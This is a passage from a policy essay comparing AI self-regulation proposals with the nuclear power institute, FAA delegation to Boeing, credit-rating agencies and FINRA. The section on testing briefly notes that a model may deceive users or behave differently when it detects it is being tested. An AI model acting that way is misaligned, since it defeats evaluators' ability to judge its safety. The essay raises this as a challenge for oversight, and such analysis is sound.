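Nuclear power is the most encouraging case. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Thomas notes that direct regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent the accident. Every operator belongs to the institute. Its inspectors, some borrowed from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

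No agency approves the institute's standards, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can shut one down. Joseph Rees (1994) shows in *Hostages of Each Other* how much the institute depended on this oversight. The institute had pressed the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the utility's board that its top managers were to blame, and two of them soon left.

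Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by 2000, and over the same period reactors' output rose from 56% of their maximum to 88%. The institute deserves only part of the credit, since the commission also tightened its rules and utilities had strong financial reasons to keep their reactors running. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which neither the institute nor the commission had noticed.

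Reactor owners also had unusually good reasons to watch one another. They mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor. And federal law requires all of them to help pay if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's insurance covers.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The FAA, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, has much more power than any body supervising AI, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

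Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials didn't know. Faulty sensor readings triggered it in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in the certification unit said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

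After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It could have grounded the plane then, but let it keep flying until three days after the second crash, by which time most other countries had grounded it. A public regulator with the power to act can still depend on the company to report problems.

Delegation doesn't always end this way. American airlines went from 2009 to 2025 without a major fatal crash, while the FAA left a lot of certification work to manufacturers. But the MAX is a warning for Anthropic's framework, in which a small agency would rely on private evaluators to find dangers.

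### Credit-rating agencies

Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch are private agencies that grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Starting in 1975, the SEC and other regulators wrote these grades into their rules, for example by letting brokerages hold less capital against highly rated bonds. In 2006, Congress let the SEC register and inspect the agencies but barred it from regulating their methods.

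Because issuers pay for their credit ratings, an issuer that finds one agency too strict can go to a competitor. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for Congress, reported that Moody's gave its top grade to an average of 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

Many people misjudged the housing market, so the downgrades alone don't prove that the fees were to blame. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found better evidence from the 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. During those four years Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. Once it also started charging issuers, the difference disappeared.

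Congress considered having an independent board assign credit rating agencies to issuers. In 2010 it told the SEC to study the idea, but the SEC never adopted it. Anthropic suggests a similar system for AI evaluators, but the White House Accord doesn't include one.

### Steele's argument and the case for FINRA

Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, draws on this history to oppose leaving AI to an SRO. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), he worries that doing so could lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes him as saying that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but can't substitute for one.

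The 2008 financial crisis is a good example of voluntary regulation failing. From 2004, the five largest independent investment banks could choose to let the SEC supervise the whole firm. By the end of September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns had collapsed and been forced to sell itself, and Merrill Lynch had agreed to be sold. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the program and said that "voluntary regulation does not work".

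FINRA's defenders can answer that this argument applies to voluntary schemes, and FINRA isn't voluntary. The worst losses of 2008 came from mortgage lenders, banks and derivatives that FINRA didn't regulate. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a public agency, was responsible for both the insurer AIG and Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail. The SEC, also a public agency, received six substantial complaints about Bernie Madoff over 16 years without uncovering his fraud. These cases don't suggest that public regulators are reliably better.

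Thomas adds that the SRO model has improved because of its scandals. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted many popular stocks at odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police the dealers but had not. The SEC censured it in 1996 and made it spend another $100 million on enforcement. Thomas notes that the SEC also made it put more public members on its board. After the Madoff fraud, FINRA created an office for whistleblowers.

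FINRA can also impose serious penalties, such as the $57 million fine it gave the trading app Robinhood in 2021, its largest ever. But its record with individual brokers is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct, so FINRA had let many risky people keep working. The researchers could discover this only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, and no comparable public record exists for AI developers.

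Other critics object to FINRA's power. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites the newspaper's earlier argument for abolishing self-regulatory organizations, which it called an "administrative state inside the administrative state". But the article argues that the model may suit frontier AI because the technology changes too quickly for ordinary federal rulemaking.

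According to Thomas, the SEC has repeatedly compared SROs with the alternatives and concluded that their expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC oversees SROs, so it was partly judging its own work. But Thomas makes a good point that a fraudster can hide more easily among thousands of brokerages than in an AI SRO with perhaps a dozen members, each of which the public and the supervisor could watch closely. He concedes that each member would also have far more political influence than a typical brokerage.

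The history of the SEC, which supervises FINRA, narrows the disagreement between the two sides. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts that in the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and let the exchanges lead. That didn't work well enough, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to change SROs' rules and review their decisions. So the version of FINRA that works tolerably well already operates within the kind of broader framework Steele wants. His objection is much stronger against SAFA, which the companies planned to start without a supervisor, than against Thomas's SRO.

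Building that framework may be difficult, though. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies so much that self-regulatory organizations will become one of the main forms of AI governance in the near term. If that's right, waiting for a strong agency could leave AI companies with no supervisor for years.

### What separated the successes from the failures

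Maureen Ohlhausen, then a Federal Trade Commissioner, said in 2014 that successful self-regulation needs clear requirements, active monitoring, effective enforcement and enough independence from the industry. BBB National Programs' *Industry Self-Regulation* quotes her list and adds that the threat of referring a company to the government helps. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes, so it has an interest in their reputation. The table compares the five older cases and AI on four more specific conditions.

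| | Real penalties? | Supervisor able to act alone? | Independent access to information? | Does one firm's accident hurt the others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | None from the program | Only under ordinary pollution law | Public emissions data, but no required outside audits | Yes |
| Nuclear institute | Insurance costs and peer pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes, strongly |
| Boeing and the FAA | Yes, but late | Yes, but slow to act | Weak | A little |
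| Rating agencies before 2008 | Few | No | Limited | A little |
| FINRA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Frontier AI in the US, December 2026 | Small state fines | Only with improvised powers | Mostly voluntary | Partly |

Five cases are too few to prove which condition matters most, but they rule out some simple theories. After Bhopal, chemical companies knew that one firm's accident could hurt them all, but members of the industry's self-regulation program still didn't cut pollution faster than nonmembers. The FAA had the power to act alone but not enough independent information to use that power well. The nuclear institute's own formal penalties were weak, but it was still effective because a public regulator could close a plant. It could also keep its grades secret without leaving the public uninformed, because the regulator did its own inspections. Google's proposed FARO would also keep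 audit reports confidential, but the proposal doesn't provide for equivalent inspections at every lab.

American AI companies don't fully meet any of the four conditions. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter, and the White House Accord has no penalties. A court might do more, since Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. The federal government showed in June that it could use export controls to take a model offline, but they weren't designed for this purpose. Evaluators still need the companies' permission to see unreleased models. The European Union comes closer to meeting the second condition, because it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for frontier models since August.

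An accident at one AI company does some harm to the others. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face increased the pressure on every developer and probably helped bring about the accord. But the companies compete for the same customers, so Anthropic could gain business from a disaster at OpenAI, while one nuclear utility couldn't gain business from a disaster at another. Congress could change this by making developers share the cost of one another's accidents, as reactor owners do. Thomas doubts that shared liability would work without a complicated insurance system, since a company may take more risks if others pay for part of the damage.

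### How far the comparison with brokers goes

A FINRA examiner who suspects that a broker took a customer's money can check the account records. The rule is clear, and two competent examiners will usually agree on whether the broker broke it. AI testers have to infer from experiments whether a new model would help build a biological weapon or deceive its users, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

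INSEAD Knowledge also argues that financial regulators know what kinds of problems to look for, while AI has many "unknown unknowns". The companies aren't looking very hard for them. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies' frameworks scored close to zero on plans to identify new kinds of risk.

A public regulator would face the same uncertainty. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarizes a paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier, who argues that the government's existing systems can neither detect these risks nor judge whether a lab's safeguards are adequate. Unsettled science is a reason to use the companies' expertise, but it also makes it easier for the companies to influence the conclusions.

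The comparison with FINRA works better for procedures. An examiner can check a company's records, much as FINRA checks a brokerage's, to see whether it restricts access to its model weights, reports incidents on time, runs the tests it promised and gives its auditor the promised access. In the study of the White House commitments, companies did worst on the security of model weights. An AI SRO could start enforcing rules on these procedures long before anyone settles how to measure deception.

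The Cato Institute would go further and split the job among several private bodies. One might test for hacking ability under the federal cybersecurity agency and another for biological risks under the health department. CAISI would set minimum standards, and only the government could block a model or make a sanction final without a prompt review. Each set of tests would then have a supervisor with relevant knowledge. But Cato also wants evaluators within a field to compete, which is risky. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's became less accurate as Fitch won more of the market.

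Certifying that a frontier model is safe is more like rating a mortgage security than inspecting a brokerage. The evaluator predicts a rare event from limited data and collects its fee before the prediction can prove wrong. How evaluators are paid therefore matters even more in AI than in the brokerage industry.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and an experiment there shows that changing this can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. AI evaluators can't measure danger as precisely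 as auditors can measure smoke, but a second team could repeat a sample of their tests. The six companies that signed the accord could set up a common fund for this before their first audits begin.
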